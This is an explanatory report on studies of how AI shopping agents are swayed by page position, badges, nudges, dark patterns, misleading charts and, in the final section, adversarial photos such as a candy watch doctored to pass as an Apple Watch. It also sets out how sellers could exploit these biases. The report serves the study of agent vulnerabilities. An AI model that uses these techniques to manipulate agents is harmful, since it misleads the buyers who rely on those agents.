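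The two larger figures extrapolate beyond most of the data. About two-thirds of the random price changes lay between a 26% cut and a 35% rise, and very few doubled a price. The formula assumes that agents respond to much larger changes in the same way. A safer conclusion is that a top-row place could offset a substantial price difference for Claude and GPT-4.1.

A large $\lambda$ can also come from a weak response to price. If two agents respond equally to a badge, the one less sensitive to price will appear to value the badge more in dollars. For this reason, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which applies the same method to a range of marketing cues, warns against ranking models by these dollar values. It also found a preference for the first option strong enough that any test based on choices has to control for it.

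### A data list removes the colours but not the order

Allouah and colleagues ran the same test with a ranked text list instead of the page. They estimated that Claude would choose the first of eight identical products about 30% of the time and the last 4% of the time. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first position, while Gemini favoured the third.

The badges had a stronger effect in the list than on the page. "Overall Pick" raised a product's probability of being chosen from 10% to 58% with Claude, 56% with GPT-4.1 and 73% with Gemini. "Sponsored" lowered it from 10% to under 2% with GPT-4.1. One likely reason is that the list gives each badge its own field, marked true or false for every product, while on a page the badge is a small label among many other details.

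Switching an agent to structured product data may therefore give more influence to whoever awards the badges.

On the page version, telling Claude to ignore position reduced the advantage of top-row products only from 1.25 to 1.04 units of utility. Also telling it that the shopper was price-sensitive cut the advantage to 0.60 and removed the effect of "Overall Pick" entirely. GPT-4.1 responded in much the same way. The page seems to influence agents' choices less when the shopper has a clear preference.

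### Are newer models less affected?

Both studies' main results come from models that shoppers are unlikely to use in late 2026. Three of Yu and colleagues' agents have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the ACES models date from 2025. Allouah and colleagues have since tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which have also been superseded. They still report that position effects differ between models, that sponsored tags make a product less likely to be chosen, and that the marketplace's endorsement makes it much more likely to be chosen.

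Tests published in 2026 have more mixed results. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and varied how much each model reasoned before answering. The agents were less likely to inspect lower-ranked products, and they inspected those in the middle of the list least often. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models reasoned little. With more reasoning, the penalty for middle positions shrank in every model that showed one.

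This may partly explain the large effects in the original ACES tests, which left out reasoning models because shoppers would have to wait longer for them. Providers that run their shopping agents at low reasoning effort to save money may make them easier to steer.

The effect of position also seems to depend on how similar the options are. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had models choose between software tools from their text listings. When the listings were identical, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose the first about 72 percentage points more often, while Claude favoured the second. When nothing else separates the options, even a slight preference for one position can decide nearly every choice.

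*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) instead scored agents on how often they recommended the right option. Position changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two points, while claims of popularity such as "Sold 50k+ units" cut accuracy in the shopping task by 18.5 to 24.5 points across the models tested. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) likewise found little position bias in most of its language models when they evaluated a randomly ordered list independently.

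Position still affects newer models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026) gave agents a page of search results and swapped the positions of two sources, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. The swap shifted the answers of nine models by 7.6 to 66 points. Too many responses were missing to tell whether it affected a tenth, Anthropic's Fable. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

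That was a test of fact-finding, but a shopping agent works similarly when it reads short listings and decides which to open. Together, the newer results suggest that position matters most when the agent first sees only part of the information, reasons briefly or is choosing between near-identical products. A vague request for a popular type of product can easily create all three conditions.

These newer tests mostly cover order and wording. The evidence on background colour and card size still comes largely from tests of four older agents, so it is the least certain to apply to current products.

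### What sellers can change for themselves

Sellers on a large marketplace directly control only the photo and the text of their listings. On a full page, small improvements to the photo had little effect. Allouah and colleagues let an AI model reword the title for a seller and found that this worked better in some product categories.

The marketplace assigns badges and positions, but sellers can influence both indirectly. A seller might earn an "Overall Pick" badge through a lower price or better reviews, if the marketplace uses those criteria. It can also buy a higher position, but its listing then carries a "Sponsored" tag, which makes agents less likely to choose it.

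The ACES estimates suggest that such an advertisement can still raise a product's chance of selection. If a product in the bottom row has a 10% chance, moving it to the top row and adding the tag would raise that to about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1, because the better position outweighs the tag's penalty. With Gemini the two effects nearly cancel out, and the chance rises only to 11%.

A seller could also put an orange background into the photo itself, if the marketplace's rules allow it, though neither study tested this. A brand with its own online shop doesn't need this workaround, but it can only steer agents among its own products there, for instance towards the one with the highest profit margin.

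Models favour different positions on the page, so Columbia Business School advises sellers to consider which agent they want to appeal to. That advice is more useful to a marketplace, which could arrange a page differently for each agent it recognises. The marketplace would have to keep testing, because these preferences can change between versions of a model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview slightly favoured the bottom row, while its replacement favoured the top.

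## Are agents easier to sway than human shoppers?

Shops have long used shelf positions and bright packaging to steer people, so an agent that favours the top row is not necessarily a worse shopper than the person it replaces. In direct comparisons, most of the tested models respond far more strongly than people to ratings and prices, but about half respond less strongly than people to sales messages. Agents also have a weakness that individual people lack, because many buyers may rely on the same model and so make the same mistake.

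### How brightness sways hungry people

In *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice* (Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues, 2011), seven hungry people ranked 15 snacks and then each made 1,050 choices between pairs of them. Eight other items surrounded each snack, as in a vending machine. To make one of the two snacks stand out, the researchers dimmed everything else to 65% of its normal brightness. They showed the display for 70 to 500 milliseconds, covered it, and had participants look towards the snack they wanted. Each participant later ate the snack they had picked in one randomly drawn trial, which gave them a reason to choose what they liked.

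When people chose between two snacks shown for less than 200 milliseconds, brightness affected their choices more than preference did. Preference mattered more at longer exposures, but brightness still had a detectable effect at half a second, equivalent to less than one place in a person's ranking of the snacks. Brightness mattered most when people liked the two snacks about equally. When the less-liked snack was brighter and ranked fewer than seven places below the other, people chose it at least 40% of the time.

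People typically take 0.5 to 2 seconds over such choices, so half a second is within the normal range. Distraction made the effect last longer in a second experiment, where five people kept a running count while choosing. Their preferences clearly became the stronger influence only at 1.5 seconds. Groups this small can show that the effect exists, but not how large it is among shoppers in general. *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences* reports a similar effect in its title.

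One explanation is that looking at an option adds to its appeal. In the attentional drift diffusion model, a person choosing between two snacks keeps a running balance of evidence, $V$. While they look at the left snack, the balance changes at each moment by

$$\Delta V = d\,(r_L-\theta r_R)+\varepsilon,$$

where $r_L$ and $r_R$ are the values of the left and right snacks to that person, $d$ sets the speed and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The factor $\theta$, between 0 and 1, discounts the snack they are not looking at. When they look right, the discount applies to $r_L$ instead. The person takes the left snack if $V$ reaches an upper limit and the right one if it reaches a lower limit.

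Suppose both snacks are worth 5, $\theta$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 1. Each moment spent looking left then moves the balance 2.5 units left, and each moment spent looking right moves it the same distance right, so the person tends to choose the snack they look at longer. If the left snack is worth 9 and the right one 2, the balance moves left wherever the person looks. This would explain why brightness has less effect when someone has a strong preference.

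*Complex trade-offs in a dual-target visual search task* describes a rival view, in which attention only collects information and does not itself favour an option. Experiments that control viewing time are evidence against this view. According to the review *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, people were 6 to 11% more likely to choose an item they had seen for 900 milliseconds than one they had seen for 300. But a longer look also gives people more time to gather information, so these results do not completely settle the question.

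### Shelf position and facings

On a real shelf, a product can also stand out through its position or its number of facings, the packs of it that shoppers can see side by side. Chandon, Hutchinson and colleagues (2008), in *Does In-Store Marketing Work?*, tracked the eyes of 348 shoppers as they looked at life-size projections of shelf photographs and then chose a product. Kim and colleagues, who use the study as a human benchmark for their own shelf tests, report these results:

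| Change | Shoppers who noticed the product | Shoppers who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the display to centre | 65% → 80% | 7.7% → 9.0% |
| Bottom shelf to top shelf | 70% → 74% | 7.9% → 8.8% (not significant) |
| More facings | 60% → 76% (facings doubled) | about 14% more choices (from 4 to 12 facings) |

Extra facings did much more to get a product noticed than to get it chosen, but being noticed is still valuable to a brand. In *Measuring the Value of Point-of-Purchase Marketing with Commercial Eye-Tracking Data*, the same four researchers estimated that attention in the store doubled the chance that shoppers would consider a brand of juice or detergent, compared with memory alone.

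Atalay, Bodur and Rasolofoarison (2012), in *Shining in the center*, found a larger effect on screens showing products in three columns. The centre column received 45.3% of choices, compared with a third under an even split. People tended to look at the centre first, but that first look did not predict their choice. A growing focus on the central product just before the decision did predict it, though this focus may partly reflect a preference that had already formed.

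### The same choices for people and agents

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents on the same product pairs. The agents received only the page's HTML, without pictures, so the results concern order, prices, ratings and wording rather than appearance.

The team's software, ABxLab, rewrites web pages before an agent receives them. In a mock shop, each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add the better product to its cart. Both products came from the same category, with prices no more than 50% apart and ratings within 10 points of each other on a 100-point scale. In two-thirds of the set-ups, one product carried a nudge, a cue that steers a choice without removing any options. Examples included "This product is a best seller!" and a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review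 site.

Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. They also recruited 30 people online, who each made 50 choices, together covering all 1,500 set-ups. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's probability of being chosen. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
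| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9* |
| GPT-5 | 16.7* | 61.8* | 24.5* | 13.4* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7* | 32.5* | 37.2* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8* | 33.8* | 31.2* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7* | 30.2* | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8* | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

People's choices shifted by about 7 points on average across the four features, compared with 13 for the least responsive model and 31 for the most responsive. The results do not fully support Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. Nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did, and only four showed a significant order effect in this version of the test, although GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first option it saw.

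The average also counts sensible behaviour as susceptibility. Most shoppers would want an agent to prefer the cheaper of two similar products, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", the second most effective nudge, is a real benefit if the offer is true. But Cherep and colleagues argue that many agents treat customer ratings as nearly decisive, even though ratings are often a poor guide to quality. They also found that agents respond more to which product is cheaper than to how much cheaper it is. A seller might therefore win many sales with a very small price cut.

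Nudges generally had the most influence when both products had the same price and rating. In those trials, they shifted Claude Sonnet 4's choices by 56 points and GPT-4o's by 62. Thirteen models also showed an order effect, and twelve of them favoured the product they saw second. No people took this version of the test, so it cannot show that agents are easier to sway than people. People might also have shifted more when the products matched, since brightness influenced Milosavljevic and colleagues' participants most when they liked two snacks about equally.

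Strong reactions in opposite directions can also cancel out in the human averages. If half the participants always chose the cheaper product and the other half took a high price as a sign of quality, the average price effect would be zero even though price decided every choice. The thirty participants each had their own tastes, whereas repeated runs of one model all reflect the same ones. Other human experiments have found larger effects than this one. Some studies that Cherep and colleagues cite found an advantage of around 30% for the first of two options.

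### Models as supermarket shoppers

ABxLab tested models from 2025 or earlier and showed them no pictures. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash, on images of store shelves. They wanted to find out whether models can stand in for people in market research. Imitating a shopper is different from buying for one, but the tests show how closely the models' responses to visual presentation resemble people's.

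The first part compared synthetic baskets with real purchases. The models received descriptions of US households, including how often each one had bought various types of product, and then filled a basket for each household. On average, a product category in a synthetic basket appeared in 29.1% of that household's real trips over the following weeks. Replaying one of the household's own past trips scored 28.8%. Drawing items from a list of the household's purchase rates, with no AI model, did slightly better than either, at 30.7%.

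The models had to rely more on their own knowledge when they received only the age and gender of Russian customers. They reproduced much of the differences between groups in alcohol purchases (a correlation of 0.56), but got the pattern for the store's own brands backwards (−0.81). A "SPECIAL" sign multiplied the models' purchases by 1.40, close to the effect of displays on human shoppers at two US retailers (1.37 to 1.54).

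The second part tested single choices. Each shelf held 12 products in four rows. The researchers moved every product through all 12 positions and reordered the letter labels so that they could estimate the effects of product, position and letter separately.

Labeling a product A multiplied its odds of being chosen by 2.3 to 8.8, depending on the model. If the product would otherwise have a one-in-twelve chance, the label would raise that chance from about 8% to between 17% and 44%. When the labels ran from M to X, the first letter gained far less, so the advantage comes mainly from the letter A itself. Sellers cannot easily exploit this, since an agent's own software normally assigns any labels, but it shows how much a detail unrelated to the product can influence a choice.

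Position is easier to exploit with agents than with people. Agents' odds of choosing a product were 1.9 to 3.3 times as high when it was on the top shelf as when it was on the bottom shelf, compared with about 1.1 times for people. When the researchers turned the picture upside down, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen favoured the bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image.

Kim and colleagues took the human figure from Chandon and colleagues and did not test people on the shelves in their own study, so the size of the difference between people and models is uncertain, especially as the human effect was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Luna also favoured the lower part of the picture in photos of real shelves. People prefer the centre of a shelf more strongly than the models do. It multiplies a product's odds by about 1.2 to 1.6 for people and by 1.03 to 1.35 for the models.

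Kim and colleagues tested three recent models and found that a yellow frame around one product multiplied its share of choices by 4.4 to 5.8. This is strong evidence that saliency still affects recent models, which the tests of coloured backgrounds could not show because they used older agents. However, the models may have treated the frame as a pointer, because people often draw boxes on images to show a model where to look. The study had no human figure for the frame to compare with. The models also answered without a reasoning step, which may have made them easier to influence.

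The models favoured the top shelf even though they could read the rest. When asked for the letter next to a named product, they were right 93% to 94% of the time, with similar accuracy on the top and bottom shelves. Human shoppers, by contrast, may miss a product because they never look at it.

Two of the three researchers work for Intellicia, a Korean company, and a government programme for start-ups funded the work. The third, Minhyeok Lee, extended a store simulator that Intellicia released into a platform for testing shops on synthetic consumers. *TwinStore* (Lee, 2026) presents the platform as a tool for store operators, brand marketers and research agencies. The researchers therefore have an interest in showing that models make good synthetic shoppers, which is their main conclusion. Reporting the models' biases serves that interest less, although they also present a way to correct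 for them.

### When many buyers share one model

Even if agents were no more biased than people on average, their mistakes could do more damage because they would tend to coincide. Suppose a trick sways one in ten human shoppers, and each responds independently. Out of 1,000 shoppers, about 100 will choose the wrong product, rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. Now suppose all 1,000 use agents that run on the same model, and the trick has a one-in-ten chance of working on that model. The expected number is still 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

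More generally, if each of $N$ buyers has a probability $p$ of being swayed, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two buyers' mistakes, the share of buyers swayed has variance

$$p(1-p)\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right].$$

The variance approaches zero as the number of independent buyers grows, because $\rho$ is zero. If the buyers share a model, $\rho$ is positive and the variance never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$, however many buyers there are.

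A seller who can test tricks in advance also raises the average number of shoppers swayed. If 20 unrelated tricks each have a one-in-ten chance of working on the model, the probability that at least one works is 88%. The seller then uses one that works, so the expected number of shoppers swayed rises from 100 to almost 880 out of 1,000. Testing the same 20 tricks on people would gain the seller nothing if each trick swayed a tenth of them.

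Real markets lie between these extremes. People share some weaknesses, such as the preference for the centre, and sellers already run tests on shoppers. Agents' choices vary from run to run, and their users give them different instructions. Buyers also use agents from several companies, whose models often favour different positions on a page. That variety offers less protection against edited photos, because their effect carried over from one company's model to another's in tests by Cherep's team. No one has yet measured how often agents make the same mistakes in real purchases.

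Models are easier to test than people. In the ABxLab study, agents completed more than 80,000 trials, while people made 1,500 choices. Lee notes that field experiments in shops take weeks and test only one or two alternatives at a time. TwinStore can send the same simulated shoppers through a store twice, changing one pack, price or sign and keeping every random draw the same, so any difference in sales comes from the change.

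Lee designed this platform to predict what people will buy, but it could also show sellers what appeals to agents. It might even work better for that, because it runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and some of those models may be choosing for real customers. Sellers can also keep repeating a test, since a model doesn't remember earlier attempts in a new session unless someone supplies that history.

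### Where agents have the advantage

Agents do not get tired or hungry, and a noisy shop does not distract them. Milosavljevic and colleagues found that distracting people by having them count coloured crosses prolonged the effect of brightness on them. An agent can put as much effort into its fiftieth comparison as its first, unless the company running it limits its reasoning to save money.

Agents can also read thoroughly. Kim and colleagues' three models identified the product with a given price on at least 69 of 70 shelves. When the shopper needed something specific, such as a thermometer, the models found the right product on 90% to 96% of shelves. This advantage applies only to what an agent opens, and in the tests on long results pages, agents often stopped before the end.

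A short instruction can change an agent's priorities. The models Kim and colleagues tested barely responded to price until the researchers told them the shopper was on a tight budget. A 1% price increase then cut a product's chance of selection by about 2.3% to 5.6%, depending on the model. Across studies of human shoppers, the same increase cuts a brand's sales by an average of 2.6%.

Cherep and colleagues found a similar effect for nudges. When they told six models that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the nudges lost nearly all their influence, while price and ratings still mattered. When they said that the user valued these recommendations highly, the models chose the nudged product almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. A user who truthfully tells an agent that they value expert recommendations can therefore make it much easier for a seller to mislead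 the agent with an invented endorsement.

An agent provider can also correct a bias for all its users at once, for instance by estimating the effect of position and subtracting it from the agent's choices. No one can do that for millions of human shoppers. But the provider has to discover the bias first, and a seller who finds it earlier can exploit it with every buyer whose agent runs on that model until the provider fixes it.

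## Do deceptive page designs work on agents?

In three benchmarks, dark patterns worked on AI agents about a third of the time, 41% of the time and roughly 70% of the time. Most of that spread seems to come from how researchers designed the patterns and measured whether agents fell for them, because some of the same models appear in both the lowest and the highest results. Results are more consistent for unwanted extras that a shop has already put in the basket, which capable agents usually leave there. Newer and larger models have not reliably done better.

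### The main tricks

Researchers sort dark patterns in different ways, but five groups cover most of what an agent is likely to meet in a shop. In the watch shop from earlier, they might look like this:

| Pattern | Example | Works mainly through |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Sorting by price sits three menus deep, while "Featured" is one click away | Procedure |
| Sneaking | A $12 warranty goes into the basket along with the watch | Procedure |
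| Visual interference | "Add a strap for $15" is a big blue button, "No thanks" is pale grey on white | Appearance |
| False urgency | "Only 2 left!" appears beside a watch with hundreds in stock | Wording, sometimes with a timer |
| Forced action | The shop demands an account before checkout, with a small link for guests | Procedure |

Only visual interference depends mainly on colour, contrast and size. The other tricks could also work on an agent that reads the page's code without seeing the page, though designers often reinforce them visually, for instance by shrinking the guest link. Two more tricks recur in the studies: fake social proof, which invents popularity ("312 people bought this watch today"), and trick wording, which uses confusing phrases such as double negatives so that clicking "no" means agreeing.

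*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) counts a design as a dark pattern only if someone intended it to deceive or manipulate. This excludes pages that are merely clumsy, though they can also lead an agent to buy a warranty its principal doesn't want.

### How researchers set the traps

Cuvin and colleagues built each of their 600 main tasks twice, once with a deceptive pattern and once without, to make sure that the pattern caused the failures. AI models generated the websites and patterns, and human checkers rejected almost 70% of the results. The six agents completed 98.7% to 100% of the tasks without a pattern, but only 20% to 37% of those with one. The pattern achieved its designer's aim in 60% to 79% of the runs that included one.

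Four of these agents ran on simple browsing software with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or one of two Gemini 2.5 models. The other two were ready-made products, Magnitude with Claude Sonnet 4 and Browser Use with OpenAI's o3. Obstruction was the most effective pattern, working in 97% of runs with the four simple agents and 89% with the two ready-made products. It worked on people 44% of the time.

Obstruction may work on agents because they take the easier route unless the instruction clearly requires the harder one. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a related result from a working paper by Wadi and Ma. The eight models they tested were less likely to choose the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and opening product details carried an artificial cost. A real shop can make opening the details take more effort by burying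 them.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents and people on live websites. A browser extension added dark patterns to pages as they loaded, such as a preselected $99.99 subscription. The 313 tasks covered 55 sites, including Amazon, Target and Starbucks. Of the 29 human participants, 25 thought the dark patterns came from the sites themselves. The five agents fell for 32% to 38% of the patterns and people for 32.5%, with no statistically significant difference overall. The participants were mostly young, well-educated and used to shopping online, so the agents might do better in a comparison with a broader group.

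In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) built TrickyArena, a testbed made up of a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, where researchers can switch 14 dark patterns on and off. They ran six agents, all using GPT-4o, three times on each of 88 combinations of task and pattern. On average, the agents fell for the dark patterns 41% of the time, but individual agents ranged from 12% to 72%.

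*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, an exploratory study by Tang and colleagues, also compared agents with people, on synthetic websites.

### Why the rates differ so much

The age of the models explains little of the gap between the two benchmarks that also tested people, since the gap appears even for the same models. In Cuvin and colleagues' generated tasks, 71% of the patterns worked on GPT-5 and 76% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 32% and 36% in Guo and colleagues' benchmark. People fell for about a third of the patterns in both studies, so Cuvin and colleagues' patterns were no harder for them.

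Comparing similar patterns is more revealing, so the table shows how often each one worked. The agent columns give the lowest and highest rates among the agents tested.

| Pattern | Agents, Cuvin and colleagues | People | Agents, Guo and colleagues | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaked or preselected extras | 50–86% | 55% | 63–87% | 56% |
| Social proof | 60–94% | 18% | 6–7% | 9% |
| Forced action | 46–72% | 34% | 8–17% | 8% |

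The two studies agree well on extras the shop has already selected. The trick works if the agent leaves them selected, which most agents do somewhat more often than people.

The studies by Guo and colleagues and by Cuvin and colleagues disagree completely about social proof, probably because they test different decisions. In Guo and colleagues' published example, a line of social pressure appears next to an unrequested free trial. The agent falls for it only if it accepts the trial, which its instruction already gives it a reason to refuse. In Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, such cues can influence which product the agent chooses. An agent told to buy the "best" air fryer needs some evidence of quality, and a false claim that many people bought one model may be all that distinguishes it from a similar one.

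Even when agents often fall for deceptive designs, buyers may lose little money. In one of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, two air fryers both cost $882.90, but one showed an earlier price of $1,669.99. The agent chose the one with the higher earlier price because it seemed better value. The misleading discount fooled the agent, but it paid no more than it would have for the other air fryer.

Whether the websites were real seems to matter less. Cuvin and colleagues also ran 100 tasks on saved copies of real pages, and the deceptive patterns worked on the agents in 55% to 71% of those runs. However, 45 of those tasks involved sneaking, which was effective in both studies, so the results can't be compared cleanly with those from invented pages.

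Other counting rules can raise or lower the rates. Guo and colleagues include hidden information, such as an extra fee that appears only when someone clicks a line of text. They count an agent that never clicks as having fallen for the pattern, even if nobody told it to look for fees. By this rule, agents fell for 85% to 92% of these patterns and people for 82%.

In TrickyArena, an agent can avoid a deceptive pattern by failing at its task. For example, the shop sneaks in a warranty, but the agent can fall for it only by reaching the checkout, so an agent that gets lost on the way is counted as avoiding it. WebArena, an academic agent, both failed the task and avoided the pattern in 67% of runs. Guo and colleagues instead excluded runs in which the agent never responded to the pattern, which made up 6% to 13% of each agent's runs.

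A real shop may use several patterns at once, so none of these figures is a rate per purchase. Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection agencies abroad, which found possible dark patterns on nearly 76% of the sites and apps examined and more than one on 67%. If a purchase involved three patterns, each with an independent 41% chance of working, the agent would fall for at least one 79% of the time. But real patterns are not independent, and some that failed alone in TrickyArena worked in combination with others.

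### When appearance matters

Guo and colleagues tested visual interference separately, using a prominent button for the option the shop wanted and a plainer one for declining. The design never worked on people or on four of the five agents, and it worked on the fifth agent about 5% of the time.

That doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments in which an orange background won clicks for a product, because several listings there fitted the request and colour could help decide between them. When a button is labelled "$0 for first month, then $16.99/mo" and the buyer never asked for a subscription, an agent that reads the label has a clear reason to click "No thanks", whatever the colours.

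A page's appearance affects agents more when it hides the correct button. Two agents that worked only from screenshots, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, fell for pop-up advertisements 34.5% of the time. Browser Use, which also reads page code, fell for them at most 7% of the time with any of the three models tested. Many of the successful pop-ups had a faint or awkward close button that was easy to miss in a screenshot but present in the code.

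The order was reversed for advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. The screenshot agents fell for 16% of them and Browser Use for 31% to 55%. In some cases, Browser Use's software had drawn a box around the button but left out the small "Advertisement" label above it. With only about 30 tests of each pattern per agent, the differences between individual agents were not statistically significant. The recorded sessions do show how each failure could happen.

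Ersoy and colleagues also tested agents with and without vision. With vision, most agents fell for more deceptive patterns and completed fewer tasks, so seeing the page does not reliably protect an agent from tricks in the page's code.

### Urgency, popularity and "Buy Now"

Evidence on false urgency is the least consistent. It worked on Cuvin and colleagues' agents in 50% to 88% of runs, but the "only a few left" notice in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop had little effect or slightly reduced sales. Sabbah and Acar (2026) report in *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, that scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects on four AI models. Of the eight promotional tactics they tested, only product ratings consistently influenced the models in much the same way as they influence people.

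One reason may be that some urgency patterns recommend a particular product as well as announcing a shortage. In Cuvin and colleagues' tests, for example, a pop-up interrupted the agent's work with the message "Buy Air Fryer B. Item Soon Gone Forever!"

Scarcity notices may also matter only when the options are otherwise similar. *Nudging Our Future* (Shulman, 2025) tested OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, in a mock shop selling four pencils priced from $10 to $20 and rated from 3 to 5 stars. One pencil also had a scarcity notice, a popularity claim or a "Buy Now" button, and each was tested in 201 runs. The scarcity notice had no detectable effect. The popularity claim multiplied the pencil's odds of being chosen by 2.3, about as much as a $1.50 price cut would have.

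The "Buy Now" button multiplied the odds by 2.9, but part of that effect may be Operator following instructions. Shulman had told it to proceed efficiently, and the button let it order straight from the shop page.

In a second test, two of the pencils had the same price and rating and were clearly better than the others. Operator chose the one with the nudge in 16 of 20 runs for each of the three nudges, including scarcity. For a given nudge, an agent choosing between the two at random would pick the nudged pencil at least 16 times in only about six of every thousand such tests. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the effect's size, but the results suggest that a shortage notice can break a tie even if it cannot outweigh a better rating.

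### Do more capable agents resist better?

Cuvin and colleagues found that deceptive designs worked more often on larger models in Qwen2.5-VL, an open family of vision-language models. The designs succeeded in 38.5% of runs on the smallest version, with 3 billion parameters, and 73.7% on the largest, with 72 billion. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more raised the rate from 37.6% to 71.2%, but more reasoning made no difference for OpenAI's o3.

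These results fall short of showing that greater skill makes an agent easier to deceive. The smallest Qwen completed only 11.7% of the tasks, so in at least half its runs neither the buyer nor the shop got what they wanted. The largest completed 38.6%. The smallest model fell for about 3.3 patterns per completed task and the largest for about 1.9, which looks like an improvement. By the same rough measure, extra reasoning did not help Gemini, whose figure rose from 2.3 to 2.6.

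The sessions suggest how more reasoning can backfire. When Gemini reasoned only a little, it closed the pop-up for Air Fryer B, dismissed it as marketing and bought a different machine. When it reasoned much more, it closed the pop-up again but later recalled it as a possible sign that the product was worthwhile, and bought Air Fryer B. Recognising a trick does not always protect an agent either. Another agent correctly identified a deceptive double negative in a question about sharing personal data, then chose the answer that allowed the sharing.

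TrickyArena shows the same tension between completing tasks and avoiding deceptive patterns. On clean pages, Browser Use completed 76% of tasks and WebArena 31%. With one deceptive pattern present, Browser Use fell for 69% of patterns and WebArena for 15%. Each of the six agents both completed the task and avoided the pattern in only 13% to 22% of runs, with Browser Use at 14% and WebArena at 18%. Browser Use finished many more tasks than WebArena, but in those extra runs it also fell for the pattern.

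All six agents used GPT-4o, so differences between models cannot explain that range. This weakens Cuvin and colleagues' conclusion that vulnerability comes mainly from the underlying model. When they changed the model but kept the same simple browsing software, the rate at which agents fell for the designs only varied between 71% and 79%. The surrounding software controls what the model sees and how it acts, and seems to matter at least as much as the model. Adding warnings or a second model to check each page made agents fall for the designs less often, but did not fully prevent it.

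The models in these benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, October 2026) offers a newer comparison, though it covers business dashboards, not shops. Each of its 140 tasks has two versions that differ only in a chart. One chart is clear and the other is misleading, for instance about which category is larger or whether a figure is rising. The agent reads the chart and submits a decision. A shopping equivalent would be a price-history graph with a cut-off axis that makes a small discount look large.

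Average success across 13 agents fell from 77.4% with clear charts to 43.2% with misleading ones. In 616 of the 689 failures on tasks that the same agent had solved with a clear chart, the agent made the wrong choice that the misleading chart suggested.

The table covers successive releases of two model families. Its last column is the share of tasks a model failed with the misleading chart, among those it had solved with a clear one.

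| Model | Success, clear chart | Success, misleading chart | Solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 37% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 36% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 51% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87% | 45% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 54% | 40% |

In both families, the middle release did worse with misleading charts than the one before it. The last release did best, but still lost about two-fifths of the tasks it could solve with clear charts. The raw drop in success can understate this loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest drop, 16 points, largely because it had solved only 61% of the tasks with clear charts. It lost 44% of those, a share similar to that of the larger models.

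*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a November test that is closer to ordinary shopping. Nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times and bought what Manic calls an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it.

If the runs were split equally, each model made 684. The eight models other than Claude Opus would then have bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average, and Claude Opus would be very unlikely to have avoided it every time by luck. But the headline figures don't show how the deal was fake, which genuine offers appeared beside it or whether the instructions asked for a bargain. The benchmarks show that any of these could change the rate greatly, so the 37% is more useful as evidence that some models still fall for fake deals than as an estimate of how often agents do so in real shops.

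Resisting fake deals also does not mean resisting other kinds of deception, as the Claude Opus models' results with misleading charts show.

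## Can a doctored image make an agent mistake one product for another?

A doctored image can make an agent mistake one product for another, but not reliably. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered a photo of a candy watch so that a model would mistake it for an Apple Watch. When they showed OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, a page of watches that included the candy watch, Atlas recommended it. In other tests, doctored photos misled some models most of the time and others hardly at all. Most sellers would probably gain more from rewriting the product description, with much less risk.

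### Why a model can misread a normal-looking photo

A vision-language model summarizes each picture internally as a long list of numbers. Training places the summaries of similar things close together, so two photos of an Apple Watch have similar summaries even if the lighting and angle differ. In an adversarial image, small pixel changes move the summary towards that of a different object. A photo of a candy watch altered this way still looks like candy to a person, but its summary is close to that of an Apple Watch.

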